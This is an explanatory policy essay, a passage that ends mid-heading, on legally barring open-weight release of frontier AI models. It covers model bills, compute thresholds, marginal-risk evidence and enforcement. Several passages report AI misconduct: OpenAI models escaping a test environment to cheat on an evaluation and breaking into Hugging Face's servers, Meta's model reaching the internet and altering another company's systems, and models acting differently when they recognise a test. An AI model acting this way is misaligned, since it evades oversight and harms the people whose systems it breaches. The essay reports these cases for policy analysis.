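# Barring open-weight release of AI models above compute or dangerous-capability thresholds

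## What would a bar on open-weight release prohibit?

A bar on open-weight release would legally prohibit developers from publishing the weights of the most capable AI models, or allow it only with a permit or after a test. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what the model does. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it.

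Developers of an open-weight model put the file of weights where anyone can download it, whether or not they also release the code and training data. (Such models are often called "open source", including in the bills below.) The developer of a closed model keeps the file and gives users access through its own service or hosts it has chosen, so it can watch what users ask for, cut off an account, or withdraw the model. A developer who has published the weights can do none of this with downloaded copies. Other people can also fine-tune those copies, or train them further, which can add abilities or remove safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.

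A law that exempts ordinary models usually defines the ones it covers by a compute threshold or a dangerous-capability threshold. A compute threshold applies to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. It is attractive because developers can calculate that number before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the large initial training run, though it acknowledges that later fine-tuning can raise a model's capabilities considerably. A dangerous-capability threshold applies to models that tests show could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks. This is closer to what regulators worry about (how well compute tracks danger is disputed), but nobody can run the tests until the model exists.

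A bar on open-weight release forbids developers to publish a model's weights, depending on how they trained the model or what it can do. It binds only developers within the government's reach. Other restrictions on open models are easy to confuse with it. A government might forbid its departments to use a particular model, or forbid cloud companies to host it, but the weights would stay on download sites and private individuals could still run them. A government might also penalise developers from a particular country, but a domestic company could then publish an equally capable model without breaking any rule.

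### The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill

The best-known early text is the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, wrote it as a model bill, a draft that a member of Congress could introduce. The Center's *Release* (2024) of 9 April describes a general system of permits, hardware monitoring, liability and emergency powers. Open weights are one of many problems the bill covers, and the list of key provisions does not mention them. *RTFB* (2024), by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the bill section by section and quotes much of it.

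In his summary, a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would sort AI systems into tiers of concern. The president would appoint its head, subject to Senate confirmation.

| Tier | Which systems, at first | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low concern | Final training run below 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| 2, medium concern | 10^24 FLOP or more, unless a higher tier applies | Register the training plan, test every month, report results |
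| 3, high concern | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Get permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
| Extremely high concern | The agency would write a definition within 12 months | Meet deployment requirements that the agency would write within 30 months |

The bill uses both compute and capability thresholds. Crossing 10^24 FLOP only triggers the monthly testing. If the model then scores 80% on any of the benchmarks listed in the bill, it moves to tier 3, and the developer has to stop training and report. The compute figure is provisional, since the agency could change the technical definitions by rule.

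To see where actual models would land, take the usual estimate of training compute: 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are, near enough, the weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network and about four on the way back, when the training procedure works out how to adjust the weights. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

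6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

That is tier 1, though not by much. The same small model trained on 21 trillion tokens would have crossed the line. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, the estimate comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, some 38 times the threshold, so it reaches at least tier 2. It might have gone higher without any alarming test result, because tier 3 also covers models at or very near the frontier, and Meta itself called the 405B model frontier-level. (The bill had a grandfather clause for existing systems, so these two serve only to show scale.)

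### An open developer applies for permits

Suppose a developer that plans to publish the weights is training a new model of the larger size. It has registered who is training the model, where and why, and the maximum compute the training will use. It has also had to give the model's final benchmark scores, which Mowshowitz found strange to require in advance. In the fifth month, the model scores 82% on one of the listed benchmarks. Training stops, and the developer needs permits to continue.

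There are four permits, each narrow in scope. A hardware permit covers one particular collection of machines. A training permit covers one system with the features the developer declared beforehand. A weights permit covers possession of one set of weights. A deployment permit covers the release of a final version to a specific set of users, and the developer must apply again if it substantially changes the model or the user base.

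Three people called "AI Judges", whom the agency picks at random, decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. They can approve it, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions such as outside audits, penetration testing, watermarks or mandatory insurance. A developer who loses can appeal to a fixed board, which may reconsider the whole case, and then to the courts. Some criteria in the judges' scoring rubrics concern the applicant more than the model: its insurance, plan for reporting incidents, record of forecasting capabilities, resources and reputation. Mowshowitz disliked these criteria because they leave room to refuse a permit to a company that has followed every rule but annoyed the government.

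An open developer can do as well as a closed one in the first two applications. The hardware rubric covers whether the developer knows who uses the machines and guards them against hackers and thieves. The training rubric covers how capable the developer intends the model to be, what theory it uses to predict the model's progress, and what happens if the predictions fail.

The weights permit is the first obstacle to open release. Its rubric covers whether the developer knows its customers' real identities, protects the weights against theft, and limits access to people who hold the proper permits, as well as how dangerous the weights are. A developer who plans to post the weights on a public site has no good way to meet the identity and access criteria, and protection against theft stops mattering on the day of release.

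For deployment, the judges would look at evidence that the system is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably behaves as intended under plausible conditions. They would look for plans to

- trace the system's use,
- keep it out of places without adequate AI safety laws,
- stop later fine-tuning or plug-ins from making it riskier,
- monitor it and, if necessary, shut it down.

They would also consider whether the AI could speed up AI development, survive and spread by itself, or contribute directly to catastrophes such as a bioweapon attack. A company that serves the model from its own computers can at least write a plan for each item on the list. Mowshowitz argued that published weights fail five of the eight considerations, because they get zero on all four of the plans and anyone can fine-tune away their alignment.

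### Is that a ban?

On paper, the bill is a conditional bar, which forbids publishing the weights of a tier 3 model unless the agency gives permission. Section 8(k), which covers open-source frontier systems, rules out automatic decisions and requires the agency to consider the risks and benefits fairly. One risk is that nobody may be able to take an open system off the market once it turns out to be dangerous. The benefits are those of "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent development".

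Mowshowitz thought the section close to meaningless. He reasoned that a model dangerous enough to count as high-concern will fail any sensible rubric once its weights are public, so it would be more honest to say that such releases are illegal. He supports the kind of rule the bill sets out and thinks releasing the weights of high-concern models is incompatible with it. The developer might still be permitted, in his view, to share the source code or training data.

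This is persuasive about the scores but less so about the outcome, because the bill sets no passing score. It leaves the criteria to the agency, and an agency that valued open models could give their benefits enough weight to approve one. But the bill also requires a permit to possess tier 3 weights, and makes it a crime to use or improve a frontier model without a permit. Everyone who downloaded the approved model would presumably need their own permit, so the release would not be open. Unless the agency wrote exceptions for downloaders, the bill would in effect ban open-weight release in tier 3. It doesn't restrict publication in tiers 1 and 2, so a developer could immediately post the weights of a 10^25 FLOP model that stayed under 80% on every benchmark and well behind the frontier.

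The bill's structure doesn't obviously deal with one consequence of that second half. The monthly tests measure the developer's own version of the model, but once a tier 2 model is public, somebody else can fine-tune it past 80%. That person would be breaking the law by improving a frontier model without a permit, but the original file would remain as available as before.

Developers would owe a duty of care and be strictly liable for harm, so no one would have to prove negligence, with an exception for bona fide error. Liability would be joint and several, so an injured person could recover the full amount from any one of those responsible, and courts could add punitive damages. Being open source would explicitly not be a defence. A developer with a valid permit could therefore have to pay for harm a stranger caused with a modified copy, and that risk alone might deter publication.

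Felonies would carry 10 to 25 years in prison. They would include defying an emergency order, training a model after the agency has refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions and lying on an application. A developer whose permit allowed only hosted access would break its conditions by posting the weights. Misdemeanours would carry six months to a year and would include deliberately sabotaging a benchmark score to escape scrutiny, which could tempt a developer just below the trigger. Mowshowitz thought this sabotage should be a felony. He also noticed that a developer who never applied for a permit would commit a lesser crime than one who applied, was refused and trained the model anyway.

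### The quarrel over user tracking

Critics attacked the bill within hours of its launch. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called it an unconstitutional prior restraint, and others objected to the new agency's powers. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made the criticism most relevant to open weights in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He wrote that open-source projects would somehow have to verify and track every user's identity and ensure that each had a legitimate, "pro-social" interest. He also wrote that the agency would govern everything from weather forecasting to weapons, and that its administrator could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months on his own authority.

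Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, replied in a letter to the editor that the bill explicitly exempted weather models and that its emergency powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. He denied that it would force all open-source projects to track their users. He added that these projects would pay no application fees, and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly so as not to disadvantage open approaches.

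Neither Chilson nor Green-Lowe is quite right about tracking. Chilson's sentence covers open-source projects in general, but the permit system starts at tier 3, and the vast majority of open projects would never come near it. Green-Lowe's reply about free applications and fair treatment doesn't answer Chilson's objection, because by Mowshowitz's account the rubrics give credit for knowing who the customers are and tracing how people use the system. For the few open models that did reach tier 3, Chilson's description is nearly accurate, except that these were items to score and not absolute requirements. Mowshowitz found weather forecasting on a list of uses that qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages, which is a much lighter burden than Chilson suggested but a little more than an exemption.

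### A blunter proposal and a milder one

In early 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI published an action plan that went further than the Center's draft, urging the US government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a page the Center dated 11 March, presented the Center's bill as a companion to that plan. It matched the bill to "Line of Effort 4" of Gladstone's 284-page document and praised the work, but added that the Center did not necessarily agree with every suggestion. Instead of an outright prohibition, the Center drafted a procedure, involving a panel of judges, that nominally leaves open whether publication will be allowed in each case.

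A year later the Center softened its proposal. The Responsible AI Act of 2025, as announced by the Center for AI Policy (2025), would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, along with makers of narrow systems. Other developers would hire independent auditors to certify that their safeguards against catastrophe were sufficient. A Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. In a May 2025 fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Green-Lowe called this a "more Republican-friendly scheme" that relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. He wrote that the Center did not ask for more because when its staff raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research with congressional aides, they got blank stares and the meeting soon ended, whereas proposing mandatory audits got them invited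 back.

For open weights, the spending floor probably matters more than the auditors. A training run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well inside tier 2 under the 2024 text, would fall outside the 2025 text if the developer had spent less than $1 billion. A developer above the floor would still face the problem that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, and would now have to find an auditor willing to certify them. The 2025 text would also limit private groups' lawsuits to disasters that had caused at least $1 billion in tangible damage, but developers, plug-in makers and end users would remain jointly liable when they had all contributed to a catastrophe. In *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center described the redraft as ambitious compared with what Congress was discussing, but also as roughly the minimum needed for "a reasonable shot at survival". It told congressional offices they were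 welcome to adopt just part of it.

### What became of the bills and the Center

No member of Congress appears to have introduced either draft. At the launch in April 2024, Politico Pro reported that the bill was "so far without any congressional sponsors", as quoted in a LessWrong post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Reason reported the same later that year. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a different bill, on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the Center welcomed it as the first federal bill to provide for robust oversight of frontier AI, which it would hardly have written if a member had already introduced its own bill. The 2025 draft seems not to have been introduced either. When Jakub Kraus reviewed the AI bills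 that members had introduced, in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, he put the Center's model legislation in a separate paragraph after them.

That issue of the newsletter also announced that the Center for AI Policy was closing. The Center had started in June 2023 with four volunteers, grown to a staff of ten and, by Green-Lowe's count, held 406 meetings with congressional offices. In May 2025 it had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. Several funders he had expected to help had turned it down. The Center now says on its website that it has run out of money and ceased most operations, except for a network of young advocates and a service that reviews draft legislation.

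*The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025), a former staff member's post-mortem, partly blames the Center, chiefly for hiring too quickly and for disagreements over direction, and partly blames funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy. Neither explanation has much to do with the merits of the bill. The former staff member knew of no other advocacy group still working on a legislative framework that strong. The idea of compulsory private audits returned in Congress in July 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill to make large frontier developers undergo independent audits (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Washington Examiner). A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license the auditors, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office.

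## Are the dangers of publication great enough to justify a bar?

The usual case for a bar is the nonproliferation argument, which holds that governments should keep dangerous capabilities from spreading because nobody can recall published weights. The developer also cannot see what people do with the copies they download or stop them from removing the safeguards. So if a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network, releasing it permanently gives that help to everyone with the hardware and skill to run it.

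Even people who favour open release mostly accept these premises. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want to let developers publish models that have passed a safety assessment, but write that open weights come with "no undo button". *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Microsoft's open letter of 24 July 2026, which Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and many other companies also signed, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Supporters and opponents of a bar disagree about how much a release adds to what attackers can already do, and about what everyone else would lose under a bar.

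### What does one more release add?

Critics of restrictions reply that only marginal risk should count, meaning the harm an open release adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out this framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). In their example, a model that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same information is already on the internet. They asked analysts to consider six points: who would carry out the attack and how, how much of it happens without open models, what defences exist, what evidence there is that open models make it worse, how easily defenders could adapt, and what the analysis assumes. When they checked seven published studies of misuse against this list, they found six incomplete. None of the six was enough on its own to show that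 open models had increased the risk, they wrote, though this didn't make the studies wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it low for software that hunts for security flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had already caused clear harm and many could run on a phone or laptop. A bar like the one in the Center for AI Policy's bill would do little about those images, since models that small would probably fall below any threshold meant for frontier models. The low rating for cybersecurity now looks outdated. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had automated the search for flaws with an open model, but by late 2026 attackers were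 using open models to run whole intrusions.

OpenAI applied the marginal-risk test before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, too little to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, then compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

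In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The altered version generally scored slightly higher than other open models. On outside tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and every model scored zero on simulated network attacks unless given hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss fell short of High in both fields, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the company published the weights.

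OpenAI was testing its own product before a planned release. The technical biases run in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training, which if anything makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps of a real attack, and a cleverer attacker might have got more out of the model.

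Wallace and colleagues also warned against looking at marginal risk alone. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores three points above the best open model so far. No single release changes much, but together they add thirty points and may take open models past a level that nobody would have accepted in one step. To prevent this, a regulator would also need an absolute limit, such as a dangerous-capability threshold.

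Part of the disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues found too little evidence to say how much open models add to most of these risks. Özcan and colleagues note that widespread catastrophic misuse hasn't happened yet, but argue that waiting for clear signs of it could be a serious mistake. They have a point, because a government that wrongly delays a release can allow it later, while one that wrongly permits it cannot take it back. But delay has downsides too, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't measure the downsides of keeping a model closed. The irreversibility of release seems to justify testing beforehand, but not a permanent ban on models that pass.

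### How far behind are open models?

The harm an openly released model can do depends partly on how long defenders have had to prepare for its abilities. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that time at four to seven months for cyberattacks.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from work a data analyst could manage to work that requires ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's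 Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In AISI's internal tests of models from 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek got less far. Lawfare described another evaluation in which the open model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with closed models released only one or two months earlier on structured security tasks, but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

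AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, and it tested only cyber skills. The estimate is also based on past results. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them.

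Supporters of a bar infer from these figures that a closed developer's safeguards protect the public for about half a year, after which somebody publishes a comparable model without them. That is a good reason to want to slow releases of the most capable models, though an American bar would not bind the Chinese companies that made both of the open models AISI tested. AISI drew the more modest conclusion that defenders have a short time to prepare. They may soon need that time. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations on 1 December to reassess their risk because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built. If those models are closed and the lag stays the same, an open model will match them between April and July 2027.

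### Do defenders need open models too?

The signatories of the July letter argued that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and answer the attacks. About a week earlier, Hugging Face, a signatory that runs the main download site for open models, had described such a case in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An autonomous AI agent broke into the company's servers through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with closed frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The attacker's data and the credentials it referred to never left the company's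 systems.

One incident can't establish that open models help defenders more than attackers, and Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. A closed developer could ease the problem by offering vetted security teams a less restricted version, although the teams would still have to send the developer their data. A bigger problem for supporters of a bar is that keeping weights private did not prevent the attack. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the intruder was a group of OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test environment to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had turned off their safeguards for the test. Uren opposed an outright US ban on foreign open models, but he expected that open models would soon be capable of similar hacking and that someone would remove their safeguards.

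*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that the NCSC had seen an increase since September in attacks by criminals using AI agents. The agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell illicit access to closed models. It also said that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability and exploited familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

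Attackers now use open models in real attacks, but the NCSC gave no figure for how many of the attacks involved them. An attacker without an open model could apparently buy access to a closed one instead. The marginal risk of open release is probably above zero, but nobody has measured it.

Officials at the NCSC have suggested that AI helps both attackers and defenders. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In November its chief executive, Richard Horne, noted that AI was helping software makers find and fix flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both men were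 talking about AI in general, so their remarks don't settle whether publishing weights helps attackers or defenders more.

Biology is a harder case for the advocates of open release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, replied to the letter within days. He agreed with much of it, but rejected the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid vaccines. Vaccinating a country takes far longer than patching software, which a company can do on millions of machines in a day. The signatories discuss defence only in terms of cybersecurity and never mention biology.

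Amodei presented this as a worry that tests should settle before release. He opposes a ban on open models as a category and prefers mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The evidence has shifted since Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which language models gave would-be attackers no significant advantage over the internet in finding information. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that by mid-2025 OpenAI was treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. If open models have lagged by even twice as long as AISI measured for hacking, they reached a similar level in 2026. That is a guess, because AISI's estimate covers only cyber skills,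 but this possibility best supports a bar.

### What would the public lose?

A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential records to a supplier. Outside researchers can study the weights directly, and AISI does some of its own safety research that way. A company that builds a product on an open model doesn't have to worry that the developer will change or withdraw the model. The signatories add that competition among model developers lowers prices. Kapoor and colleagues note, among other caveats, that weights alone don't reveal the training data and that more competition among models is unlikely to reduce the market power of the few companies that supply the chips.

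The threshold determines how much of this a bar would destroy. The signatories themselves advise organisations to run efficient, specialised models for most work and to keep frontier-scale ones for "genuine frontier problems". If that is good advice, a bar that covered only the frontier would leave most hospitals, banks and start-ups with the models they need. Outside scrutiny would suffer more, since outsiders could no longer download the models that most need examination. Developers could still give some researchers access, but they would choose which ones.

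The objection about concentrated power is more serious, and a high threshold doesn't resolve it. A bar at the frontier would leave the most capable models with the few companies that can build and host them, and those companies alone would decide what the models may do. Kapoor and colleagues thought this decision should reflect more people's views as AI comes to control how people get information. The signatories also call a small set of closed models single points of failure, which thieves can breach and which can go wrong in ways outsiders can't detect. (Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia sell the computing that open models run on, so they have an interest here, as Anthropic does on the other side.) These concerns don't make a dangerous release safe, but they do suggest that a government that adopts a bar should also put duties on closed developers, such as security standards and access for outside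 researchers.

### Can developers publish safer models instead?

A bar would be unnecessary if developers could publish weights that lacked the dangerous abilities and nobody could easily restore those abilities. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach for biology by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out documents that contained terms linked to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about weapons-related biology, with no observed loss on unrelated subjects. They also withstood attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

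These were small models, weaker than other open models of their size, and the questions were harmless proxies for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models could still use such knowledge when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, and no defence withstood a combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues also doubted that 10,000 steps is enough in absolute terms, since anyone able to run the first hundred could cheaply run thousands more. They hoped that good training data would be harder to obtain than computing power.

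Mild filtering of training data may achieve very little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it cut several biology datasets by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut.

Hacking skill may be harder to filter out, because so much of it is ordinary programming. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management, not a lack of security skills. Suppose a new model would have scored 90% on a hacking test, up from 30% for the previous model, but scores 80% because the developer removed cyberattack material from its training data. The removal would have eliminated only a sixth of the gain. The lower score also wouldn't establish that attackers would find the model less useful, or that they couldn't train the missing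 skill back in.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by AE Studio working with Anthropic, describes a different approach, in which most of what a model learns from, say, virology papers ends up in a separate module that the developer can later delete. A developer could then publish the weights without the module and keep the complete model for vetted laboratories. In models of 800 million parameters, the researchers made separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never having trained on the data, and malicious fine-tuning restored little of the knowledge. Results were similar in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

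Frontier models are much larger than that. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train a modular model to follow instructions. Their larger models were also still better, in absolute terms, at the deleted subjects than their smaller ones. Anthropic has not used the method in its products and isn't sure it ever will.

None of these methods is good enough yet to replace a bar, but they affect which kind of bar makes sense. A bar above a compute threshold would treat a filtered model like an unfiltered one of the same size, so developers would gain nothing by filtering. Under a conditional bar with a dangerous-capability test, a developer could remove the dangerous ability and then publish, but testers would also have to try to restore it. The imagined model that still scored 80% on a hacking test would be a difficult case under such a law, because a regulator would have to decide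 whether that score is low enough.

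## Could a bar be drawn, enforced and upheld in court?

However a regulator judged that borderline model, the law would first have to settle which models a developer must submit for testing. Compute is the obvious candidate because auditors can check it. Besides multiplying parameters by tokens, they can work from the hardware. Imagine 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, that run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds:

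10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The bills for chips and electricity leave a record of these numbers.

### Is compute a good guide to danger?

Training compute is a poor measure of capability, and getting worse. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The US government had set 10^26 as the threshold for closed models in its January 2025 export rule, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. A bar on open-weight release at the same threshold would have let Anthropic release the weights of some of the most capable models in the world. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's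 training compute had usually been too high, so a regulator would need the developer's own records.

Any fixed number also goes out of date. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same level of capability. If that continues, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take

- 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 after one year,
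- 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

After about two years and seven months the figure drops below 10^24, the level at which the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have begun monthly tests. The sixfold rate is an estimate from past models and could change. Even so, a legislature that kept its threshold fixed would allow the release of more capable models every year, while cutting it sixfold every year would soon mean regulating university laboratories.

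Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the compute count even less informative, because the new model's total leaves out the compute used to train the stronger one. In July 2026 the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its open model Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*).

Compute can still be a useful criterion. LawAI, a legal research institute, told a California working group on frontier models that policies with different aims should use different criteria to decide which models they cover. A threshold that only triggers a test can be low and crude, because the developer of a harmless model loses some time and money and then publishes. If crossing the threshold bars publication outright, the public never gets the harmless model. Even if compute only triggers tests, a regulator would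 want a way to require testing of a model that used little compute but was unexpectedly capable.

### What would a capability test miss?

Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. One reason is that attackers can make many more attempts than testers do. AISI gave each model five attempts at its short hacking tasks. If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is about 10% (1 − 0.98^5). An attacker who downloads the weights can try 200 times, which raises the chance to 98%. This matters more for hacking, where the attacker can see at once whether an attempt worked, than for biology, where checking may take weeks in a laboratory. Attackers may also connect the model to better tools than the testers had, and some models behave differently when they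 recognise a test.

Someone also has to run the tests. The developer knows the model best but wants to release it. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* proposes that developers assess each model under independent oversight, from an industry body or the government, and that only vetted researchers get the riskiest ones. Outside testers can make mistakes. During cybersecurity testing by a vendor called Irregular, a misconfiguration let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet, where it altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, almost four weeks after it opened the model to the public. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), which describes the case, argues that the government should review both open and closed models.

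For open weights, the hardest part is testing models that don't exist yet, because other people will fine-tune the published file. MacCarthy notes that removing its safeguards can take minutes. He mentions an open Chinese model without its safeguards that answered when a researcher asked how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, though he doesn't say whether the answer would have worked. So testers should do what Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss, and train the model to be as dangerous as they can before measuring how dangerous it is.

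The law would then have to state how strong an attacker they should imitate. Suppose it specifies a budget of $5 million. If fine-tuning became cheaper at the same rate as training, sixfold a year, the same work would cost about $140,000 two years later. Nobody has established that it does, but if so, a model that had passed a test against well-funded criminals would by then be exposed to much poorer ones. A regulator can allow for this by demanding a wide safety margin, but that also blocks models that would have been safe. I see no way to choose the margin from test scores alone, because it depends on how much risk the public will accept.

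### Can a government enforce it?

A bar is easiest to enforce before a model's weights are first uploaded, because few companies can train a frontier model and the American ones have offices and bank accounts that a court can reach. Enforcement is much harder once the weights are out. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only. Within about a week somebody had put them on a file-sharing network, and copies kept circulating even though Meta asked websites to remove them.

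MacCarthy thinks people give up on enforcement too quickly. He opposes a general ban on open models but would outlaw those that fail a safety assessment. He argues that bad actors seeking a banned model would still have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that US law can reach all of these. Hosting is concentrated, and Özcan and colleagues count more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face alone.

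The size of frontier models helps his case. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Just holding the file would take 13 of the 80-gigabyte chips common in data centres, and most criminals would have to rent them. But a cloud company doesn't normally inspect what its customers run, and a customer could rename or alter the file, compress it, or rent from a company abroad.

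MacCarthy compares such a ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some people break them. The comparison works better for cybercrime than for pandemic pathogens. The harm from cybercrime depends largely on how many attackers have good tools, so making a model harder to get and use would reduce it. But one competent group with one copy of the model might be enough to cause a pandemic, so taking the model off Hugging Face a week after release would achieve little.

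Opponents also argue that restriction pushes use away from hosting companies, which can log requests, to places where nobody monitors it. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that broad controls may lead people to move to more lenient jurisdictions and leave the government knowing less about where models are going. This is a good argument against banning a model that thousands of people already have, but a much weaker one against stopping a release that hasn't happened.

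### Could export controls do the job?

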